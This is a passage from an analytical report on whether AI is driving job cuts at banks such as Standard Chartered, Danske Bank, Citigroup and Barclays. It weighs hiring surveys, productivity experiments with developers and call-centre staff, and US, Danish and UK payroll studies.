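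Most of the anger was about the wording. The claim was that technology would replace employees, which neither Barclays nor American Express said so plainly. But the plan runs to 2030, so many of the replacements are still forecasts. Winters's denial that he was cutting costs is harder to accept. The Daily Star's *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* reports that Standard Chartered raised its targets for shareholder returns in the same strategy update, and replacing salaries with cheaper software cuts costs, whatever the motive.

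Winters also said that staff who wanted to retrain would get "every opportunity to reposition", so the bank should dismiss fewer people than the number of roles it removes. Cutting 7,800 jobs over four years would remove about 2.4 per cent of all staff a year, less than half of what Barclays is cutting in 2026. Standard Chartered could probably make many of these cuts by not replacing people who leave.

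Norman (2026), *From mild to wild*, reports that a senior banker insisted to journalists over lunch on the day of the announcement that there was no AI jobs cull. But the column also reports that Morgan Stanley had doubled its forecast of job losses from AI, with the top of the range at 20 per cent of the sector.

### Danske Bank and Citigroup

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest lender, cut jobs twice in the first half of 2026. It announced 420 cuts in February, including about 230 in Denmark and 114 at a service hub in Lithuania. In May it announced 262 more, 199 of them in Denmark, according to *New round of reduncancies in Danske Bank* (2026), a statement by the bank's staff union, Finansforbundet. The two rounds total 682 jobs, roughly 3 per cent of a workforce of about 20,000.

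Danske Bank's February round of cuts targeted back-office and administrative work, and the stated reason was digitalisation and efficiency, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that keeps a database of large restructurings. "Digitalisation" could mean AI, but it could equally mean simpler technology such as online forms. The May round affected compliance, finance, financial crime prevention, technology and the division that serves personal customers. In June, after announcing both rounds, the bank extended an agreement with Amazon to speed up its use of AI and raise productivity.

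In Finansforbundet's *Very hard to understand Danske Bank terminations* (2026), Kirsten Ebbe Brich, who chairs the union's branch at the bank, argued that a bank with very solid results had no need to lay off so many people. Unlike Unite's complaint, hers did not accuse the employer of using AI as an excuse.

Nordea, another large Nordic bank, was more open about AI's role in its plan to cut 1,500 jobs, about 5 per cent of its workforce. It said that "the impact of AI and process optimisation" was one reason it expected to have fewer employees, Computer Weekly reports. Jimenea and Ramos (2026) of S&P Global found that staffing at the region's six largest banks had already fallen by 1.2 per cent during 2025, to 107,681 full-time equivalents. It was their first decline in at least five years.

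Citigroup's plan is older, and AI was not the reason for its original target for job cuts. In September 2023 its chief executive, Jane Fraser, started a reorganisation to reduce bureaucracy, which cut the layers of management from 13 to eight. In January 2024 the bank told investors that it would cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026, about 8 per cent of its 239,000 staff. Two years later it had about 226,000 employees and had begun to cite efficiencies from technology as one of several reasons for further cuts.

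| Firm | Jobs | Share of staff | Period | Main roles | Stated link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | About 7,800 | 9.5% | 2026 to 2030 | Human resources, risk, compliance | Replacement, partly in the future |
| Danske Bank | 682 | About 3% | Announced February and May 2026 | Back office, administration, compliance, technology | Digitalisation only |
| Citigroup | 20,000 | About 8% | 2024 to 2026 | Management layers at first, then more widely | None at the start |
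| Barclays | About 5,000 | 5% | 2026 | Support functions, including developers | Productivity gain for developers |
| American Express | About 3,500 | 4.5% | Not given | Management layers | Anticipation, loosely |

The cuts at Standard Chartered, Danske Bank and Barclays all affect support and processing jobs, and HSBC's possible 20,000 cuts would fall mainly on similar work. One reason is that operations teams follow set procedures to turn agreements into completed transactions, and AI automates procedural work most easily, as Toulon (2026) argues in *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient*. Marianne Lake, then head of consumer banking at JPMorgan Chase, said in May 2025 that the operations team was "at the tip of the spear" in using AI tools.

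But banks would probably cut these departments anyway, because they bring in no revenue directly and employ many people. Corporate functions account for 63 per cent of Standard Chartered's staff, so even cuts made at random there would fall mostly on support work. Barclays cut similar departments in 2023 without mentioning AI. Danske Bank hired heavily to fight financial crime after a money-laundering scandal at its Estonian branch, and some of the posts it is closing may have existed to deal with the aftermath.

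### The forecast of 200,000 bank jobs

In a survey published on 9 January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, forecast that global banks would cut as many as 200,000 jobs in the next three to five years, a figure that articles about AI and banking often repeat. The chief information and technology officers surveyed expected AI to bring a net cut of 3 per cent to their banks' workforces on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Job Losses May Top 200,000 as AI Replaces Roles* (2025). Bloomberg Intelligence considered jobs in the back office, middle office and operations most at risk.

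The survey was small, and eWeek's *AI Expected to Replace More Than 200,000 Wall Street Jobs* (2025) reports 93 respondents, nearly a quarter of whom expected deeper cuts than the average. Shibu's *AI Could Replace 200,000 Jobs on Wall Street* refers instead to executives at 93 major banks. If several respondents worked for the same bank, the survey covered fewer than 93 banks.

None of these reports explains how the figure of 200,000 was calculated from 3 per cent. The obvious method is to take 3 per cent of the banking workforce, which would need to be about 6.7 million people (200,000 ÷ 0.03). That is about six times the staff of the six largest US banks, so the figure would have to cover a large part of the world's banking industry.

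Multiplying in this way can give a very inaccurate total if the average gives every respondent equal weight. If a bank with 10,000 staff expects to cut 5 per cent and one with 300,000 expects to cut 1 per cent, the average answer is 3 per cent, which suggests a loss of 9,300 of their 310,000 jobs. But the two banks expect to cut only 3,500 (500 + 3,000). Bloomberg Intelligence may have weighted the answers by size, but the news reports don't mention any weighting.

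The respondents were also the executives who buy and run technology. They know better than most what the systems can do, but they seldom decide how many people work in compliance or lending. Expectations can be self-fulfilling too, since a manager who expects AI to save 3 per cent of jobs may cut the budget by 3 per cent and then see whether the work still gets done.

The forecast is almost two years old. A net cut of 3 per cent over three to five years is 0.6 to 1 per cent a year. Employment at the six largest US banks fell by about 1 per cent during 2025, a loss of about 10,600 jobs according to Advisor Perspectives' *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026).

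This decline is weak support for the forecast, because Wells Fargo accounts for all of it. Wells Fargo shrank by more than 12,000 people, so the other five banks together must have added at least 1,400. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, had been cutting staff for years as part of a wider effort to turn the bank around. The same six banks also lost roughly 22,000 jobs in 2016, when none of them had generative AI.

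Wells Fargo's headcount has continued to fall. McMurray reports in *Wells Fargo is "immensely bullish" on AI... kind of* that it was 8 per cent lower in October 2026 than a year earlier. Scharf now says that AI helps the bank's engineers write code faster and has sped up loan decisions. AI may therefore explain more of the recent cuts than of the earlier ones, though the bank was already shrinking.

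The job cuts planned at Barclays and Standard Chartered are well above 3 per cent, but those figures don't subtract people hired, whereas the survey covered net change. The forecast period doesn't end until between 2028 and 2030. So far the predicted direction looks right for some banks, and the share of cuts due to AI is unknown.

### Banks that are hiring

Evident, a firm that sells benchmarking to financial companies, ranks large banks on their use of AI. JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and RBC took the top places in its October 2026 index, according to Crosman (2026), in *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens*. HSBC fell out of the top ten, according to Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (2026). The same day, the *Financial Times* described HSBC's AI push in UK wealth management.

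"So much for AI killing all the jobs," Evident (2025) wrote when the number of AI staff at the 50 banks it tracked grew by more than 25 per cent. That figure covers only what Evident calls AI and data talent. According to Burges Salmon's *AI in financial services*, the category includes people who develop AI, engineer data, put AI software into use, manage AI products or check the risks of AI models. It excludes payments clerks and financial advisers. Talent also made up 45 per cent of a bank's score in Evident's 2025 index, so a bank can climb the index by hiring AI specialists, and the leading banks rank highly partly because they have done so.

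AI roles at the banks Evident analysed rose from just over 60,000 in September 2023 to nearly 80,000 in March 2025, while total headcount fell by 3 per cent over two years, Banking Dive reported. These banks must employ well over a million people, so that fall is more than 30,000 jobs. Since they added almost 20,000 AI specialists, the number of other staff must have dropped by around 50,000 or more. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, Evident's co-founder, said at the time that AI roles "may be the only safe jobs in banking right now."

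DIGIT gives better figures for later in 2025, with AI staff up 24.8 per cent and all staff up 5.3 per cent. The two sets of figures may cover different periods or different banks, and mergers can raise a bank's headcount without creating any jobs. In both sets, AI specialists fared much better than other staff.

Job advertisements also suggest strong demand for specialists. Banks had posted 139,819 AI-related vacancies in 2026 by early October, up 49 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Bank AI Job Postings Jump 49% as Agents Go to Work* (2026). This count may overstate AI hiring, because a bank can advertise one job several times, fail to fill it, or add "AI" to the description of a job it would have advertised anyway.

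*The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reported analyses which found that the companies deploying the most AI were generally recruiting more people as well. This is evidence that adopting AI does not always shrink a workforce. It does not show that AI created the jobs, because a growing company can afford both more software and more staff. Eight days later, *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reported that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed AI. The two reports are compatible, because a bank can recruit engineers while leaving operations posts empty.

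### What bank executives report

In a 2026 survey of 206 bank executives, only 3 per cent, or about six people, said AI had led to workforce reductions at their firms, according to American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet*. But among executives at large national banks, 33 per cent expected significant headcount reductions within 12 months.

The 3 per cent may be too low. Only 28 per cent of the executives said that AI was making their banks more efficient, which is surprisingly few for an industry so keen on the technology, so they may have named only the main effect they had seen. An executive may also not know why another department cut a few jobs. The 33 per cent reflects what managers are planning for, which is useful because they control the budgets, but it doesn't show whether AI will be able to do the work.

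The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of firms it has run with the Financial Conduct Authority. The first three focused on how firms used AI and managed its risks, and included little about staffing.

### Whether employers hire people back

Employers are likely to refill the posts they cut if AI cannot do the work. In February 2026 Careerminds, a firm that sells outplacement services for laid-off staff, surveyed 600 human resources professionals. According to its report, *AI-led layoffs* (2026), 52.1 per cent said their organisation had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. The report also promotes a product that helps employers decide which roles to cut, so Careerminds benefits if readers conclude that employers have been choosing badly.

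The 52.1 per cent rehiring figure covers only some employers, so it does not mean that half of all employers reversed their layoffs. Careerminds interviewed only people whose organisations had made layoffs in the past 12 months, according to the method note in HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs*. Of these people, 78.8 per cent (about 473) attributed layoffs to "technological advancements" such as AI, a description that includes ordinary software. The report introduces the rehiring figure with the words "When organizations did rehire", which suggests that it excludes those that never did.

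Careerminds did not publish the question behind the 52.1 per cent figure, so it is unclear how many organisations answered it. If all 473 did, the figure represents 246 organisations, or 41 per cent of the 600. If only the 68.3 per cent that had refilled at least a quarter of the roles did, it represents about 168, or 28 per cent of the 600.

The survey covered only layoffs from the past year, which also skews its figures on how quickly organisations rehired. Careerminds reports that only 2.1 per cent waited more than a year to rehire, but hardly any could have waited that long. An organisation that cut jobs in January 2026 had had only a few weeks to reconsider when it was surveyed.

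The survey also relies on managers' memories. An HR manager can probably recall whether a post was refilled, but may be less reliable on why it was cut or whether the new employee does the same work. Only 8.4 per cent said they would repeat their restructuring unchanged, but most managers would change something about any large project in hindsight. A more telling result is that 21.4 per cent said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, while 66.1 per cent said it had replaced some of them. Most respondents therefore thought AI had taken over at least part of the work, even in a survey that emphasises regret.

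The recruitment firm Robert Half found that about 32 per cent of US hiring managers who had eliminated roles mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or similar positions, according to IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy*. In finance the share was 44 per cent. These are shares of managers rather than jobs, so a manager who cut 50 posts and refilled one would presumably count as having rehired.

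## Experiments and payroll studies on the kinds of work affected

Refilling a post after cutting it shows an employer that it still needs someone to do the work, but not how much faster that person could do it with AI. Researchers have measured this speed gain far more closely for software developers than for call-centre staff or clerks. Several recent studies of financial advice test the advice itself, which provides only partial evidence on whether a bank needs fewer advisers.

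### Software developers

The early trials with software developers had conflicting results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three randomised trials of a code-completion tool, which suggests the next lines as a developer types. Across 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 per cent. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI.

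METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, in which AI no longer appeared to slow developers down. It began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The ten who had also taken part in the earlier trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

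Both numbers are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most.

Two larger studies avoid this problem by using company records, though neither assigned the tools at random. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed engineers at Microsoft after it began to roll out Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI widely in January 2026. Both tools are agents, which can carry out a series of programming steps on their own. The study counted merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that the team has accepted. Engineers who took up the tools in the first week merged 24 per cent more (plausible range 14.5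 to 33.7 per cent) over the next four months than a statistical model predicted from colleagues who never used them. The gain did not clearly fade.

When Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the same model as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, which is some evidence that early adopters weren't already speeding up. The engineers had used AI inside their code editors for several years, so the 24 per cent comes on top of any gains from those older tools. But people who adopt a tool in its first week are unusually keen, and a merged pull request can be large or trivial. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

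He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company nearly reached that target in April 2026. Using records for 802 developers, the researchers estimated that output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with practice. Working longer explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

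The gain was concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in old ones, which matters for large banks because they run a lot of old software. This fits Venkatakrishnan's remark that Barclays had to modernise its infrastructure before it could benefit from AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer also roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat, so quality had not visibly suffered by the time the study ended. Banks may be less willing to review code this way, because a missed error could make a payment system fail.

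An increase in code also doesn't produce an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub to match developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With every generation of tools combined, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. Their data don't cover software that companies write for internal use, which is much of what a bank's developers produce.

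Cross's statement that AI lets Barclays employ fewer developers is plausible, because the gains since late 2025 are large enough to allow some cuts if the bank doesn't want more software. But those gains can't show how many developers Barclays could do without. The Microsoft and software-company studies also end in April 2026, before the release of today's strongest models.

### Customer service and clerical staff

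The best-known study of service work is old by AI standards. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. With the same number of problems to solve, the company would have needed about 13 per cent fewer agents (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15).

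The assistant used an early language model, and a person still handled every chat. The voice agents that American Express has launched can hold conversations themselves, so a productivity gain of 15 per cent is a poor guide to their effect on staffing. If an AI agent completes a third of calls without help, staff have a third fewer calls to handle. The remaining calls are likely to be harder and longer, so the need for staff would fall by less than a third.

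Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Postings fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many tasks that AI can automate, such as basic administration and data entry, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The study also found that two jobs equally exposed to AI can fare very differently, depending on which tasks AI can do. A clerk who only copies figures from forms is easier to replace than one who also rings customers to sort out mistakes.

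Goldman Sachs found that call centres and software publishing were among the industries furthest below their past employment trends, according to City AM's *Goldman*. This suggests weak demand for staff, but call centres have been losing work to websites and cheaper countries for years, and the comparison can't separate those causes from AI.

### Financial advice

General-purpose AI models can already give investment advice. In the survey for *AI Financial Advice* (2026), about half of respondents said they used language models for personal financial advice. The study found that this advice departs from standard economic theory on how people should save and invest over a lifetime. The advice also varied with users' gender and financial literacy, partly because people asked different things and partly because models responded differently to otherwise identical prompts.

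*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested how much AI investment advice depends on a client's stated willingness to take risks. Seven models from five providers recommended how much of their money 800 real households should hold in shares, and the researchers changed only the household's answer about risk. The models relied heavily on that answer, although 41 per cent of households in a national US panel gave a different one two years later. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made some of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended shareholding for clients unwilling to take any risk from 4 to 22 per cent of their money.

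A human adviser can ask a follow-up question when an answer looks odd. Adding three more questions about money reduced the swings in advice for some models, but did not detectably reduce them relative to the differences in advice between people. Human advice is also imperfect. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites earlier research that found human advisers tailor portfolios to their clients only to a limited extent.

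In its own experiment on pension portfolios, people followed AI advice to a substantial degree. The advice mainly changed how much risk they took and did not reliably improve their returns for a given level of risk. Older automated services, known as robo-advisers, have done better on this measure by spreading investors' money more widely. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), models did better than people at recognising investment fraud and at resisting pressure from investors who already believed in the scheme. AI can therefore do parts of an adviser's job well, but in another part it is too sensitive to a single answer.

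These experiments test advice that AI gives directly to savers. They don't measure how many more clients an adviser can serve with AI, so they don't show whether AI explains HSBC's reported adviser cuts.

UK rules still require a qualified person for some of the work. An individual who advises retail customers on investments must hold a recognised qualification and work under a firm's authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority. Anyone with a pension worth more than £30,000 that promises a set income for life must take regulated advice before swapping it for a pot of savings, and a pension transfer specialist must give or check that advice. Firms may offer automated investment advice but remain responsible for whether it suits the client. The regulator has written rules for "targeted support", in which a firm suggests an option to a group of similar customers without fully assessing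 each one. A bank could therefore serve many ordinary savers with few advisers, but would still need specialists for complicated pensions.

### Why faster work need not mean fewer workers

Suppose a team does 100 hours of work a week. AI can help with a share *s* of those hours and makes that part *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. If the amount of work the team produces also grows by *g*, the staff it needs changes by this factor:

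(1 + *g*) × (1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*))

With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 2, AI cuts 40 of the team's 100 hours to 20, so the same output takes 80 hours and the employer needs 20 per cent fewer people. If output grows by 25 per cent, the work takes 100 hours again (80 × 1.25) and the employer needs the whole team.

| Share of time AI helps with | Speed on that share | Growth in output | Change in staff needed |
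|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 times | None | −20% |
| 40% | 10 times | None | −36% |
| 40% | 2 times | 25% | None |
| 40% | 2 times | 40% | +12% |

When the tool's speed-up rises from 2 to 10 times, the saving less than doubles. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 60 hours would remain, so the saving could never exceed 40 per cent. At that point, extending AI to more of the job matters more than making it faster.

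How much output grows depends on demand from customers or managers. A call centre's customers are unlikely to ring much more often because agents work faster, so the centre would probably need fewer staff. Cheaper financial advice could attract savers who now go without it. Software development is somewhere in between. A bank usually has a list of software it would like to build, as American Express did in July, but the list is finite and some items have little value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

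The formula leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. If the team in the example spends 10 more hours a week on checking, it needs 90 hours instead of 80, which halves the saving. With 20 hours of checking, there is no saving. The formula also leaves out new work that AI creates, such as writing rules for its use.

Employers also can't always cut jobs in proportion to the time saved. If a help desk must have two people on duty all night, it still needs both even if each works 20 per cent faster. A large bank can combine time savings across many teams more easily than a small one, but only if its staff can move between teams.

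The formula also covers headcount but leaves out the price of the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an extreme case at Meta, where one employee's use over 30 days could have cost more than $1.4 million. Most people use far less, but an employer saves money only if it cuts more in salaries than it spends on AI.

Choosing the wrong measure of output can distort the answer even more. Taken at face value, a 180 per cent rise in commits per developer would let an employer produce the same number of commits with 64 per cent fewer developers (1 − 1 ÷ 2.8). The 30 per cent rise in releases implies only 23 per cent fewer, so managers who count commits could cut far too many jobs.

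### What US payroll records show

Payroll data show what employers did with these gains, but not why. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or help with.

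They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups had kept pace with the other three, it would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of 89, so the shortfall is 19 per cent (1 − 89 ÷ 110). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers had no comparable gap.

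The shortfall came from less hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and the rate at which they left fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute that discusses the same data, notes that employment among older customer service representatives stayed fairly stable or grew. American Express's slower hiring of customer service staff matches this pattern better than its removal of managers. Barclays' cuts to existing posts don't match it well unless many of those posts are or become vacant.

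Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with the AI model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Youth employment fell where people handed tasks over, but not in the same way where they worked alongside AI. This is the study's strongest sign that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously follow that division.

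### Why a Danish study found no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reached a different conclusion about the cause. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, office clerks and financial advisers.

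They compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots with workplaces that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Total hours changed in the same way at both, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2 per cent. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, but the estimates for single occupations are much less precise, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect on financial advisers.

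Early-career employment also fell in Denmark, in fields including software development and customer support, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others. Young workers' share of these jobs declined by 0.6 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that. Eighty-five per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

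Both studies find that total employment in exposed occupations held up and that young workers did worse. They differ on whether AI caused the decline among the young, for three likely reasons.

The US study compares occupations, so anything else that hurt exposed occupations after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. The Danish study avoids this problem by comparing employers within the same occupation, but it could miss a decline caused by AI or the expectation of it. If companies stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work later, those that haven't adopted it may cut back as much as those that have, and the comparison would show no difference.

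The Danish and US data also cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most workers were using chatbots but coding agents like those Microsoft rolled out in 2026 were not yet widely used. The US data run 18 months longer, and the gap was still widening when they ended.

Researchers also define adoption differently. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* describes a Harvard study of 65 million US workers, which found that junior employment at AI-adopting firms fell by 9 per cent within six quarters while senior employment was unaffected. This contradicts the Danish result, but the study infers adoption from advertisements for jobs requiring AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who uses general tools like chatbots. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganising in other ways.

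### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and offshoring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for the US decline by adjusting for how strongly each would affect an occupation. The table shows the gap in job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed occupations, at firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
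| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0, not clearly different from zero |

Higher interest rates look like a weak explanation. US rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them barely changes the gap, and the decline continued after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

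Education is a more serious alternative explanation, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the range from 9 to 18 points is a fairer summary than either end.

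Employers also hired heavily for jobs exposed to AI during the pandemic. Relative to other jobs, youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020, then returned to its earlier level by November 2022. Employers reversing their over-hiring can explain that return, but not easily the three and a half years of decline that followed. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations changes the result very little, so the pattern isn't confined to the industry best known for over-hiring.

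Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it is premature to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring because the occupations most exposed to it are often also the easiest to do from home. Employers may be reluctant to train beginners remotely. The study used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The difference may lie in the data, since payrolls record workers' ages, while online career profiles give only an idea of their seniority.

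Offshoring is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If a bank moves clerical posts from New York to India, US payrolls shrink in exposed occupations just as they would if AI had replaced the workers. One partial test is to look only at jobs that are hard to do remotely, and therefore hard to move abroad. Young workers also lost ground in the more exposed of these jobs, which include bank tellers and receptionists. Offshoring therefore can't be the whole explanation, but tellers are weak evidence of an AI effect because banks also need fewer of them as customers switch to apps.

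### Britain and the finance industry

Klein Teeselink also studied British employers, using data on 75 million periods of employment. Firms with the highest exposure to AI cut total employment by 4.5 per cent within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, according to British Progress. The effects were largest in high-wage occupations and in London, which makes the study more relevant to Barclays and HSBC than the US or Danish studies. But it measures exposure to AI rather than recorded use. Some of the effects could also come from remote work, since well-paid London office jobs are among the easiest to do from home, or from the steep rise in British interest rates during the period studied.

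The closest US figure for finance combines financial firms with professional services and information companies. In these industries, the gap among young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 23 percentage points in the ADP data and 21 points in a large Census Bureau survey, though the survey's margin of error runs from 7 to 35 points. The two sources disagree much more across the whole economy, where the gaps were 13 and 2 points respectively. The evidence of a decline is therefore firmer for office industries like banking than for the economy as a whole. But it concerns people in their early twenties, and Barclays, American Express and HSBC have not published the ages of the staff they are cutting.
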